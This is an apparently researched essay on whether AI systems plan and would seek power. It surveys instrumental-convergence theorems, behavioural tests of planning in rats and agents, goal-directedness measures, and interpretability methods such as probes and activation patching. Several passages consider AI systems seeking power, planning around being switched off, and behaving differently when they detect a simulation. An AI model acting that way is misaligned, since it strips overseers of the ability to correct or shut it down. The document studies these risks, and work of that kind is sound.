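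Real choices rarely fit the table, because nearly every action opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of situations by power can cover every case and still predict what an agent with unknown goals is likely to choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12, leaving the remaining nine at 1/12 each. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes the rest equally gets an expected utility of 1 from the first option and about 0.92 from the second. An agent that wants one outcome and is indifferent among the others gets about 0.11 from the first and 0.25 from the second. We therefore need to know something about the agent's goals to say which option gives it more useful power.

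The prediction is strongest for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute power, which would let it bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser would prefer another situation, and many would give up a lot to reach this one. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Instrumental convergence may predict very little in a world with many competing agents, where even the most powerful cannot hope to dominate and trying is risky. So how strong the argument is depends on how capable AI systems become relative to everyone else, as well as on whether they plan.

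Other theorems make narrower assumptions. Theorems from reinforcement learning, including later ones by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli and by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, assume that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards or that developers trained it to do so. An earlier theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares assumes an agent that distributes resources among separate regions of the world. Tarsney's framework avoids these assumptions, but it excludes agents that are averse to seeking power as such, and he doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be even roughly random.

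Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without anyone having lost any. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way. Even then, disempowering people might not be the best way to keep options open. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that it could close some off, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

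### Weak and strong senses of planning

Carlsmith tried to define planning and strategic awareness so that the prediction about power-seeking follows from them. But he warns that the prediction may not follow from "sufficiently weak/loose versions of those concepts", and that it is easy to switch between weak and strong versions in the course of the argument.

His own definition could easily lead to this mistake, because it covers both the planner that was too impatient to collect the resource and the version of the grid system that never considers gaining power. Someone could show that a system is a planner in this broad sense and then predict that it will seek power, but the prediction holds only for planners that look far enough ahead and include power among their options. Tarsney's results also assume that the agent maximises expected utility.

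To apply the argument to a real system, we therefore need to know what its planning covers. A robot that plans its way through a maze will probably find a new route if someone blocks a corridor. Whether it would also plan around someone about to switch it off depends on whether its model includes the switch and how being switched off would affect its chances of getting out.

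## What can a system's behaviour show about whether it plans?

We learn little about whether a rat or a robot is planning by watching it run through a familiar maze, because a planner and a creature of habit will usually take the same route. Psychologists have worked on this problem since at least the 1930s, usually by training an animal, changing something that matters, and seeing what it does before it can learn from the results. A planner should adapt at once, because its choice depends on what it now expects to happen, while an animal acting from habit should carry on as before.

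### Rats, levers and mazes

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published two classic experiments of this kind in 1930. In *Introduction and Removal of Reward, and Maze Performance in Rats*, one group of rats found food at the end of a maze every day, another never did, and a third found it only from the eleventh day on. After the third group first found food, their errors dropped sharply almost at once, to about the level of the rats that had always found it. They had apparently learned the layout while they wandered unrewarded, which Tolman called *latent learning*. If reward only strengthened the turns that led to it, they would not have started learning until day eleven.

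The other experiment, *"Insight" in Rats*, tested detours. Three routes of increasing length led to the food, and the short and middle routes shared their last stretch. During training, the rats learned to prefer the shortest open route. Tolman and Honzik then blocked the shared stretch. After running into the block on the short route, a rat that follows a ranking of habits would try the middle route next, while a rat that works out that both routes are blocked would go straight to the long one. Most of the rats went straight to the long route.

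*Outcome devaluation* changes only how much an animal wants the result of its action. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind for free. They then made some rats ill after eating the lever's pellets and others ill after eating the free ones. Finally, they tested the rats on the lever without delivering any food, because a rat that received a pellet it now disliked could have learned from that to stop pressing. Rats that had been made ill after eating the lever's pellets pressed less, as a planner would. In later work by Adams, rats with much more practice on the lever kept pressing even after its pellets were devalued. An action can therefore start out depending on its expected result and later become a stored solution, with no visible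 difference until someone changes the value of the result.

*Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors*, by Nathaniel Daw, Samuel Gershman and colleagues (2011), introduced the *two-step task*, which uses hundreds of choices to test whether people plan. The participant picks one of two symbols. Symbol 1 leads to screen A 70% of the time and to screen B otherwise, and symbol 2 does the reverse. Each screen offers another choice that may pay money, and the chances of winning drift slowly.

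The revealing trials are those with an unlikely transition. Suppose a participant values both screens at 0.5, picks symbol 1, happens to land on B and wins, which raises the value of B to 0.6. A planner now compares

$$V_1 = 0.7(0.5) + 0.3(0.6) = 0.53, \qquad V_2 = 0.3(0.5) + 0.7(0.6) = 0.57,$$

and switches to symbol 2, although it has just won with symbol 1. A habit-follower repeats symbol 1 because a win followed it. Daw and colleagues found signs of both patterns in people's choices.

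### The same tests for an artificial agent

These tests apply fairly directly to artificial agents. Suppose developers train an agent in a maze where the left corridor leads to room A in four steps and the right corridor leads to room B in six. A three-step passage connects the rooms, and the reward is always in A during training. Afterwards, the developers freeze the agent's network so it can't learn any more. They then either move the reward to B or put a barrier across the left corridor, and show the agent an updated map.

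| System | Reward moves to room B | Barrier closes the left corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-time planner | Goes right on its first attempt | Goes right and through B to A on its first attempt |
| Policy of stored solutions | Goes left to the empty room | Goes left and gets stuck, or falls back on another habit |
| Look-up table | Goes left, unless it has entries for this reward position | Goes left, unless it has entries for this barrier |

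Without the map, a planner would also go left, because its model would be out of date, so failing the test doesn't show that a system cannot plan. Passing isn't conclusive either, because an agent trained in thousands of mazes with the reward in different places may have learned a general rule that covers this one, much as the searchless chess network copes with positions it has never seen. The test needs a kind of change that training did not cover, which is hard to arrange for a language model that has read a large part of the internet.

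Moving the reward and blocking the route also test different things. The neuroscientist Peter Dayan described a way of storing predictions in 1993, now called the *successor representation*, that handles one change and not the other. The agent stores *N*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), the (discounted) number of visits it can expect to make to each place *s*′ after taking action *a* in place *s*. It then values the action by combining these visits with the current rewards:

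$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} N(s,a,s')\,R(s').$$

When the reward moves to B, the agent applies the new rewards to its stored visits and goes right without tracing a route, so it would pass a devaluation test. When a barrier closes the left corridor, its stored visits still link going left with reaching A, so it goes left and would fail a detour test. It has a kind of world model, but it can't work out the consequences of a change in the layout.

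### Passing the two-step task without planning

Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed that a system can produce the planner's pattern on versions of the two-step task without looking ahead at all. One way to do it is to treat the last result as a cue:

- After a win on A or a loss on B, pick symbol 1.
- After a win on B or a loss on A, pick symbol 2.

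A system can learn this rule by ordinary trial and error, because the rule works well whenever one screen is much better than the other. A system that follows it also switches to symbol 2 after the unlikely win on B, as the planner did. Akam and colleagues were especially worried about experiments on animals, because animals need long training, which gives them plenty of time to learn such rules.

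Recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward in their internal activity, make the problem harder. In *Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System*, Jane Wang, Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) trained one on the two-step task with a *model-free* algorithm, which strengthens rewarded behaviour without building a model of what leads to what. After they froze its weights, the network still adjusted its choices from trial to trial in the pattern expected of a planner.

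This may not be a false positive, even though the training algorithm was model-free. "Model-free" describes how the weights changed during training, and the frozen network could be running a quite different procedure. Wang and colleagues argue that the network had learned a learning procedure of its own. It might track how good each screen is and combine this with what it has learned about the transitions, which would be planning, though only over two steps. But it might also be following something like Akam's rule, and the pattern of staying and switching doesn't show which it is doing.

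Another obvious test is to reverse the transitions, so that symbol 1 usually leads to B. After a win on B, a planner that has noticed the reversal picks symbol 1, while a system following the rule still picks symbol 2. However, if the transitions never changed during training, the network may have fixed them in its weights, and it would then fail even if it plans. A fairer version would vary the transitions throughout training and test the network on combinations it has not seen. Even then, the two-step task has so few situations that a slightly longer list of rules could cover them. Passing is probably evidence that a system uses the structure of the task somehow, but only weak evidence that it looks ahead.

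### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

The tests so far need an experimenter who can think of the right change. Another approach is to measure how much assuming that a system has a goal helps us predict what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases such a measure on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps in this way.

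Their simplest example is a mouse with a piece of cheese to its left or its right. The mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. To score it, we first write down a hypothesis about what it wants, such as a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. We then need to know how a mouse with this goal would behave. Since it may be more or less competent, MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success it could have, and at each level they assume that its behaviour is otherwise as random as possible. For a single choice *d* in situation *s*, this gives

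$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d',s]}},$$

where β measures how reliably the mouse picks the better option. The score, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, is the predictive accuracy of the best-fitting β minus that of a uniformly random guess:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right],$$

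with *n* the number of options. The best fit for the mouse is β = log 2, which predicts a move towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average log-probability of its choices is then −0.50, against −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. So would a mouse that always avoided it, because the same utility function with a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly.

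If the goal is unknown, an algorithm can search through many utility functions for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where an agent has to reach a corner without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. Scores fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. When they enlarged the target area, the score for the actual goal also fell, because doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing that goal. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares, which fitted the goal of reaching only those squares.

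One of their theorems bears on instrumental convergence. Suppose an agent's choices affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, such as how much money it has. The agent then scores at least as high for goals about money as for goals about the final outcome. Anyone watching for power-seeking can therefore look for the intermediate aim without knowing what it is for. But the score can't distinguish an agent that wants money for its own sake from one that has worked out that money would help it achieve something else.

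MEG is close to Carlsmith's standard, since both concern whether goals predict behaviour. It is much less informative about planning. The complete chess table makes the same moves as the engine it copies, so it gets the same score, and a squirrel that hoards nuts by instinct might score very well on "having food in winter". MacDermott and colleagues also warn that the score can change with the conditions in which the system acts. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and take them to different parts of the environment.

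The score also depends on which variables the utility function can reward. If it can reward exactly the actions a policy takes, any policy that never acts at random gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think we would learn little from scoring a language model on the text it outputs. A system may also get a low score because the chosen variables leave out what it was pursuing. Computing the score requires running other policies in the same environment, and may take too much computation in large environments.

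### Does a language model use the abilities it has?

A system can do badly at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't apply itself, and a score based on performance mixes the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate them. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it by

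$$\text{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{capable}} - R_{\text{random}}},$$

where *R*<sub>capable</sub> is the result the model would get if it fully used its abilities. Suppose a model has to build a tower from two blocks. Choosing at random gives 15 cm on average, the model's measuring skill should allow it to reach 17 cm, and it actually reaches 16 cm. Its score is 0.5. A model with poor measuring skill could still score 1 by making full use of what it has.

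To estimate *R*<sub>capable</sub>, Everitt and colleagues test each skill separately and then simulate a model that combines them properly. All four main tasks involve three to five virtual blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high:

- *Information gathering*: build the highest possible tower from two blocks. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement is off by about 10%.
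- *Cognitive effort*: divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- *Plan and execute*: work out the same division and build it, while 20% of actions go wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt.
- *Combined*: do all of this without being told the heights.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all of them now well behind the most capable systems. Most did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short when measuring blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and built a poor tower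 anyway.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about them. The score also differed from plain performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but two scored very high because they built as well there as when building was the only task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were excellent when they only had to build but no better than the others on the full task, so their scores were lower. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

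A low score is not clear evidence that a model doesn't plan. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early may be efficiently pursuing another objective. The method also assumes that a model can see how the subtasks fit together, which is itself part of planning. A model that couldn't would score low because it lacked planning ability, not effort. Everitt and colleagues checked the logs and found that models nearly always understood how the subtasks fit together, though on three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

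High scores have a similar problem. As an additional test, Everitt and colleagues counted how often a model measured a single block before answering, on the theory that a more motivated model would persist for longer. But some of the weaker models got stuck repeating the same command, which raises the count just as persistence would. The researchers acknowledge that the count does not separate habit from deliberation.

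### World models hidden in behaviour

A system that plans needs a world model, so we might look for evidence of one in its behaviour. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have one, whatever its architecture or training. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can recover the model.

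The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, where every state can be reached from every other and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent sees the state it is in, receives a goal as an instruction and never acts at random. A goal can have up to *n* stages in sequence and can include alternatives, such as "fix the machine, or find an engineer and tell her". For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

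The proof works by giving the agent revealing choices. Suppose a robot is familiar with a sticky door that opens with probability 0.3 on each push. We tell the robot that it will push the door ten times and must first press one of two buttons. If it presses blue, it succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times, and if it presses red, it succeeds if the door opens more than *k* times. The chance of at most two openings is 0.38 and the chance of at most three is 0.65, so the best possible robot presses red when *k* is 2 and blue when *k* is 3. By changing *k* and seeing where the robot switches buttons, we can learn from its choices alone that the door opens about three times in ten.

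Repeating this for every state, action and result yields the whole model. If *p* is the true probability of a transition and *p̂* is the estimate, then

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

A goal of ten pushes has 21 stages. With δ = 0.1, this guarantees that the estimate for the door is within about 0.15 of the truth. With a hundred pushes (201 stages), the error is at most 0.05. An agent that handles longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model, even if it often fails at them.

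Richens and colleagues also prove that we can't recover anything about the probabilities from a short-sighted agent, meaning one that is perfect only at goals it must achieve with its next step. Such an agent has to identify the best action, but it doesn't have to estimate how likely any action is to work.

Richens and colleagues tested the recovery method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error of the recovered model fell from about 0.17 for the least experienced agents, using short goals, to about 0.03 for the most experienced, using long ones. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But the agents were built to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that the method can find a world model that is known to be there, without testing whether a model-free agent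 would acquire one.

The theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, it leaves open whether the agent uses that model to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and every history would also satisfy the theorem. We could recover the door's probability from the table's entries, even though an agent using the table would look up each action without working out its consequences.

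*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) makes this gap easier to see. It extends the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random and to environments that the agent can only partly observe, as long as δ is below one half. It also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough for agents that never act at random. The extension works because the goals in the proof require so little skill. After pressing the button, the robot can wander at random, because it will eventually reach the door often enough and there is no penalty for taking a long time. It only has to get the first choice right, which depends on knowing which result is more likely. Cifuentes notes that the theorem might fail if the agent also had to be quick.

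The proof therefore extracts something closer to a forecast than a plan from the agent. This is still relevant to strategic awareness, because a system that could reliably pursue long and varied goals involving companies, computers and people would probably have an accurate model of them. But the real world isn't finite, unchanging and fully visible, so the theorem supports this conclusion only by analogy.

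### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

Even if we recover an agent's world model, we may not be able to predict what the agent will do after its surroundings change. A delivery robot, for example, might use a door with a lamp above it. The lamp is lit exactly when the door is unlocked, and the robot goes to the door only when the lamp is lit. Its model may represent the lamp as a sign that the door is unlocked, or as the thing that unlocks it. The robot's behaviour so far is consistent with both. If engineers now give the robot a switch for the lamp, a robot with the second model will turn the lamp on and drive into a locked door.

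*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, 2025) derives theoretical limits on how well an observer who has seen an agent act in one environment can predict what it will do in another. The paper assumes that the agent acts on a world model, which gives the observer a considerable advantage. Prediction is still limited because different sets of beliefs can fit the same behaviour but lead to different actions when the environment changes.

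This is consistent with the theorem about general agents, which concerns new goals in the same environment. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge. An agent can achieve every goal perfectly in a fixed environment without knowing which of two things that always occur together causes the other. Carlsmith's argument depends on predictions about changed environments.

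### Does goal-directedness depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score like MEG describes how well a formal model fits a system rather than a property of the system itself.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections rely on odd cases. If the mouse's maze contains no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other, so a mouse that wanders at random can't be told apart from one that is looking for cheese. If the "mouse" is a stone, it can't act on a craving for cheese even if it has one. These cases do little to weaken MEG, which gives a score of zero whenever a system can't affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard accept this for the maze without cheese, but add that zero is then the highest possible score as well as the lowest.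 A zero can therefore mean that the system had no chance to show what it wants. This matters for power-seeking, because a system that has never had access to anything worth taking will look harmless.

Planning is also harder to detect from behaviour when other agents are present. If there is a second mouse in the maze, each mouse's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the known methods for such cases need strong assumptions about how the agents reason, and that the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical limit, since the risk argument is about systems that deal with people and often with other AI systems, but it does not show that there is nothing to measure.

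They also doubt that looking inside a system would help, because different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its weights, but it did no better than chance. This is a fairly weak test because it compares the raw weights of many separately trained networks, whereas researchers usually study the activity of one network as it works.

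Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. For any goal that fits its behaviour, there is a slightly more detailed one that fits equally well. The server system from the last section raises the same problem, because its record didn't show whether it would obstruct a manager.

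Experiments can distinguish between particular pairs of goals, even if they can never rule out every alternative. Offering the mouse bread shows whether it wants cheese or will take any food, and making it ill after eating cheese shows whether it still runs to the cheese out of habit. A detour test can show planning even if we don't know the exact goal, because it works for anything the animal will make an effort to reach. Rajcic and Søgaard accept measures of goal-directedness as useful tools in suitable settings, provided that researchers make their assumptions clear. That is enough for Carlsmith, who wants to predict what a system will do and doesn't claim that its goals are facts independent of any description.

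The goals that are most important to tell apart lead to different behaviour only when a system could gain real power, and it would be reckless to give a system that chance just to see what it does. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend observing systems in realistic simulations, and accept that the results are only as reliable as the simulation's match to real use. If a system can tell that it is in a simulation and behaves differently there, the match could be poor in a way that is difficult to detect.

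## What can a system's internal workings show about whether it plans?

Researchers can record and change every number a neural network computes, so they can look for planning directly instead of inferring it from behaviour. They can do this without giving the system a chance to gain real power.

A network turns its input into a list of numbers. Each layer computes a new list from the one before, and the last layer gives the output. The numbers in between are the network's internal states, or *activations*. They change with the input, while the weights that govern each layer's computation stay fixed after training.

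Suppose a network reads a map of the maze from the last section and then outputs one move at a time. It keeps its earlier activations in memory, so what it computes at the entrance can affect later moves. A few steps in, it reaches the junction. If the reward is in room A, the left route takes 4 steps and the right route takes 9. If the reward is in room B, the left route takes 7 and the right route takes 6. The network always takes the shorter route, and we want to know whether it compares the two routes.

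Evidence from inside the network comes in four grades, from weakest to strongest:

| Grade | What researchers find | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | They can read a future action from an internal state | Information about the action exists in advance | Whether the system uses it, and so every part of the definition |
| 2 | Changing that state changes the later action | The system carries out something it settled earlier | Whether it has a world model or an objective |
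| 3 | The same state also shapes the steps that lead to the action | The steps form a plan | Whether the plan is a stored solution, and what objective it serves |
| 4 | The system represents alternatives, predicts their outcomes and takes the better one | A world model guides the choice, and the system ranks some outcomes | How it would rank outcomes that nobody has tested |

### Reading the turn in advance

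A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations. In the maze, they would record the activations **h** at the entrance over thousands of runs, note which way the network later turned, and fit weights **w** and a constant *b* so that

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b)}}$$

matches the turns as well as possible. If there were only two activations, the probe might learn **w** = (2, −1) and *b* = 0. Activations of (1.5, 0.5) would then give a score of 2.5, and a 92% probability of turning right.

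If the probe also works on new runs, the activations at the entrance contain information about a move the network hasn't made yet. This is weak evidence of planning (grade 1). *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future outputs, but producing them takes no planning.

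The probe may also work out the shorter route itself. The activations at the entrance presumably contain the map in some form, and the map determines which route is shorter, so a powerful enough probe could learn to solve the maze even if the network never does. And a network can carry information that it doesn't use. For example, a probe might read the colour of the maze's walls from the activations even though the colour doesn't affect any move.

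Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for probes that learn too much by themselves. They studied probes that identify a word's part of speech from a language model's activations. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so the probe has to memorise each word's label. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

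A linear probe, the kind in the formula above, scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, so its selectivity was 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Because this second probe could memorise even random labels well, its high score on the real task is much weaker evidence about the language model.

In the maze, researchers could label each map "left" or "right" at random, train the probe on some runs through each map, and test it on other runs through the same maps. If the probe learned the random labels nearly as well as the real turns, its success with the real turns would be weak evidence that the system plans.

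*Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that the control score may not depend on the probe alone. Hewitt and Liang's results lend this some support, because the same linear probe learned the random labels better from the language model's first layer (71.2%) than from its second (65.2%). A control task also guards only against the shortcut it was designed for. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes states from different points in a model's written reasoning. A probe could do well there just by telling early states from late ones, so one of the controls gives all states at the same point the same random label.

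### Measuring information without a probe

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, use a method that doesn't train anything to predict the model's future output. They record the activations from all but the last layer while a model reads its prompt, and train a separate network to compress each recording into one of 256 codes. This network learns only to keep enough information to reconstruct the recording roughly. They compress the final-layer state behind each later output in the same way, into 64 codes. Then they count how often each pair of codes occurs together and compute the *mutual information*,

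$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

which measures how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other.

Suppose the activations at the maze's entrance compress into two codes, and the network turns left and right equally often. If the code always matches the turn, the mutual information is 1 bit. If it matches 80% of the time, the mutual information is 0.28 bits, and if the two are unrelated, it is zero. It would also be zero if the network always turned left, even though a probe would then predict every turn correctly. For the same reason, a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 scores zero.

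Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small language models and found that the task affected how far ahead the models' activations (their internal states) carried information. One task was to continue sentences in an artificial grammar. The activations from reading the prompt contained the most information about the next token (the next word or symbol), and only about a fifth as much about the token ten places later. In the other task, a model read a shuffled list of connections between numbered nodes and had to write a path from node 1 to node 2. When the path had two intermediate nodes, the activations contained more information about the second intermediate node than the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to a person working backwards from the goal.

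They also tested whether the models kept track of paths they didn't use. Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy that started at node 1 but never reached node 2, with no intermediate nodes in common. When the model wrote one of the correct paths, they compared how much information its earlier activations contained about the other correct path and about the decoy. For short paths, the activations contained 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy. For paths with four intermediate nodes, the ratio was 1.45. Models trained to predict several tokens at once had ratios of 6.3 and 1.8.

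So the models distinguished an unused solution from a dead end before they answered. But the two correct paths were equally good because they were the same length, so the experiment couldn't show that the models chose a path by its predicted outcome. A model that worked backwards from node 2 might mark both paths without comparing them. The method also yields only averages over many prompts. The amounts depend on how the compression works, so they can be compared only within one experiment. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues didn't change any activations, so their results remain at grade 1.

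### Changing the state

To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers have to intervene. The simplest intervention is *ablation*, which sets some activations to zero or to their average value. If the network turns at random after researchers ablate the activations that the probe relied on, those activations probably matter. But ablation can hurt performance for many reasons, so researchers also need to ablate randomly chosen activations for comparison. In Hanna and Ameisen's experiments, random ablations sometimes hurt performance too.

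*Activation patching* is more specific, because it replaces activations with those from a different run. In the maze, researchers would run the network with the reward in B and save its activations at the entrance. They would then run it with the reward in A, replacing only the activations at the entrance with the saved ones. If the network now turns right, although the map shows the reward in A, the swapped activations determined the turn. By repeating the swap at different layers and moments, researchers can locate the information the network uses.

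Patching and probing can give conflicting results. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found two large language models in which a probe could read the upcoming rhyme from the model's internal state at the end of a line of verse, but swapping that state had almost no effect.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, patched a real network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. Its two routes lead to different places, unlike those in our example. One goes to the cheese and the other to the top-right corner, where the cheese had always been during training. In 11 of the 128 grids of activations in one layer, the high values follow the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues replaced these 11 grids with grids from other mazes and checked whether the network's most likely move changed where the two routes split.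 The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The grids therefore affect the choice mainly through the cheese's position, with some influence from other things.

*Steering* changes activations by hand instead of copying them from another run. Mini and colleagues set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value, which often made the network move to the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so the network must also track the cheese in ways they hadn't found. They also computed a *steering vector*, the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it often made the network ignore the cheese, but adding it didn't make it seek cheese more.

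In the two-activation example, steering might change (1.5, 0.5) to (0, 0.5). The probe's estimate for "right" would fall to 38%, but that follows from the probe's formula, so we learn something about the network only if it turns left. Researchers must also make the change well before the turn, because if they alter the last layer at the junction, they are more or less choosing the move themselves.

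If the steered network turns left at the junction, the evidence reaches grade 2. The network settled something at the entrance and acted on it later, which is part of executing a plan. But a stored routine can do the same. The network could have learned one fixed sequence of moves for each position of the reward, and swapping the activations would start the other sequence.

### Shaping the steps on the way

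Suppose the right corridor has a locked door, and the key hangs in an alcove between the entrance and the junction. Researchers patch in activations from a run in which the network went right. If the network walks past the key, turns right and gets stuck, the patched activations control only the turn. If it fetches the key first, they also affect the earlier steps that make the turn useful, which is grade 3.

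Hanna and Ameisen count something as planning in a language model only if an internal representation of a later word has two effects. It must cause the model to write that word, and it must also cause the model to write a context that the word fits into. Their example of the difference is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and ablating that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would probably write "is" anyway, so the representation hasn't shaped the words in between. A representation of "accountant" that leads a model to write "an" instead of "a" would meet both requirements.

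Tracing such effects is difficult because single activations often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a separate network to express the activations as a much longer list of *features*, nearly all of which are zero for any given input. A *sparse autoencoder* does this by reconstructing the activations, while a *transcoder* takes the input to one component of a layer and reproduces that component's output. Researchers then work out what a feature represents from the inputs that activate it most and the outputs it makes more likely.

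A *feature circuit* is a diagram of how strongly each feature raises or lowers others, from the input to the output. For our maze network, it might have an arrow from "reward in B" to "go right", and others from "go right" and "door locked" to "fetch the key". Researchers can test each arrow by ablating or boosting the feature it starts from. Hanna and Ameisen's method leaves out features that work by changing which earlier parts of the input the model draws on at each point (its *attention*), because it treats attention as fixed.

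In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) looked for a world model in transformers they had trained to read a maze as a list of connected squares and write out the path to a target. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found features that each stood for a connection between two neighbouring squares. Switching one of these features on or off could make the model behave as though it were in a different maze, although switching features on worked better than switching them off. This is evidence that the models met one part of the definition of planning, that it has to be based on a model of the world. But every maze had only one route to the target, so the models never had to compare routes.

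A network that fetches the key may still be using a stored solution if the key was in the same alcove throughout training. Researchers would have to move the key to see whether the network works out the steps.

### Comparing the routes

Grade 4 comes closest to Carlsmith's pattern of a planner that predicts outcomes and picks the best. With the reward in B, researchers would look for states that represent the length of each route, 7 steps on the left and 6 on the right, and then edit them. If the network chooses by comparing the lengths, changing the left route's length from 7 to 5 should make it go left, while changing it to 10 should make no difference. Adding 3 steps to both routes should also leave the choice unchanged. A network that has only learned to go right when the reward is in B might represent both lengths too, but editing them would not affect its choice.

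Even showing that a network represents the route it doesn't take is hard. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, gave language models written descriptions of small branching graphs and asked them to choose between two first moves. Sion originally planned to probe for the end point of the rejected branch. But in all 300 graphs checked, that end point was the state with the lowest reward in the prompt, so a probe could have succeeded by finding the smallest number. Sion then chose a state halfway along the rejected branch, but a probe could identify that state by elimination if it could tell which states belonged to the chosen branch.

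Even a complete demonstration of grade 4 would leave much of the objective unknown. The edits would show that our network chooses a 6-step route over a 7-step one, but not whether its objective is to save time or energy, or what it would do if the shorter route led past someone about to switch it off. The cheese network is a simple example. In its training mazes, going to the cheese and going to the top-right corner were almost the same thing. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network went to the cheese in some mazes and towards the corner in others.

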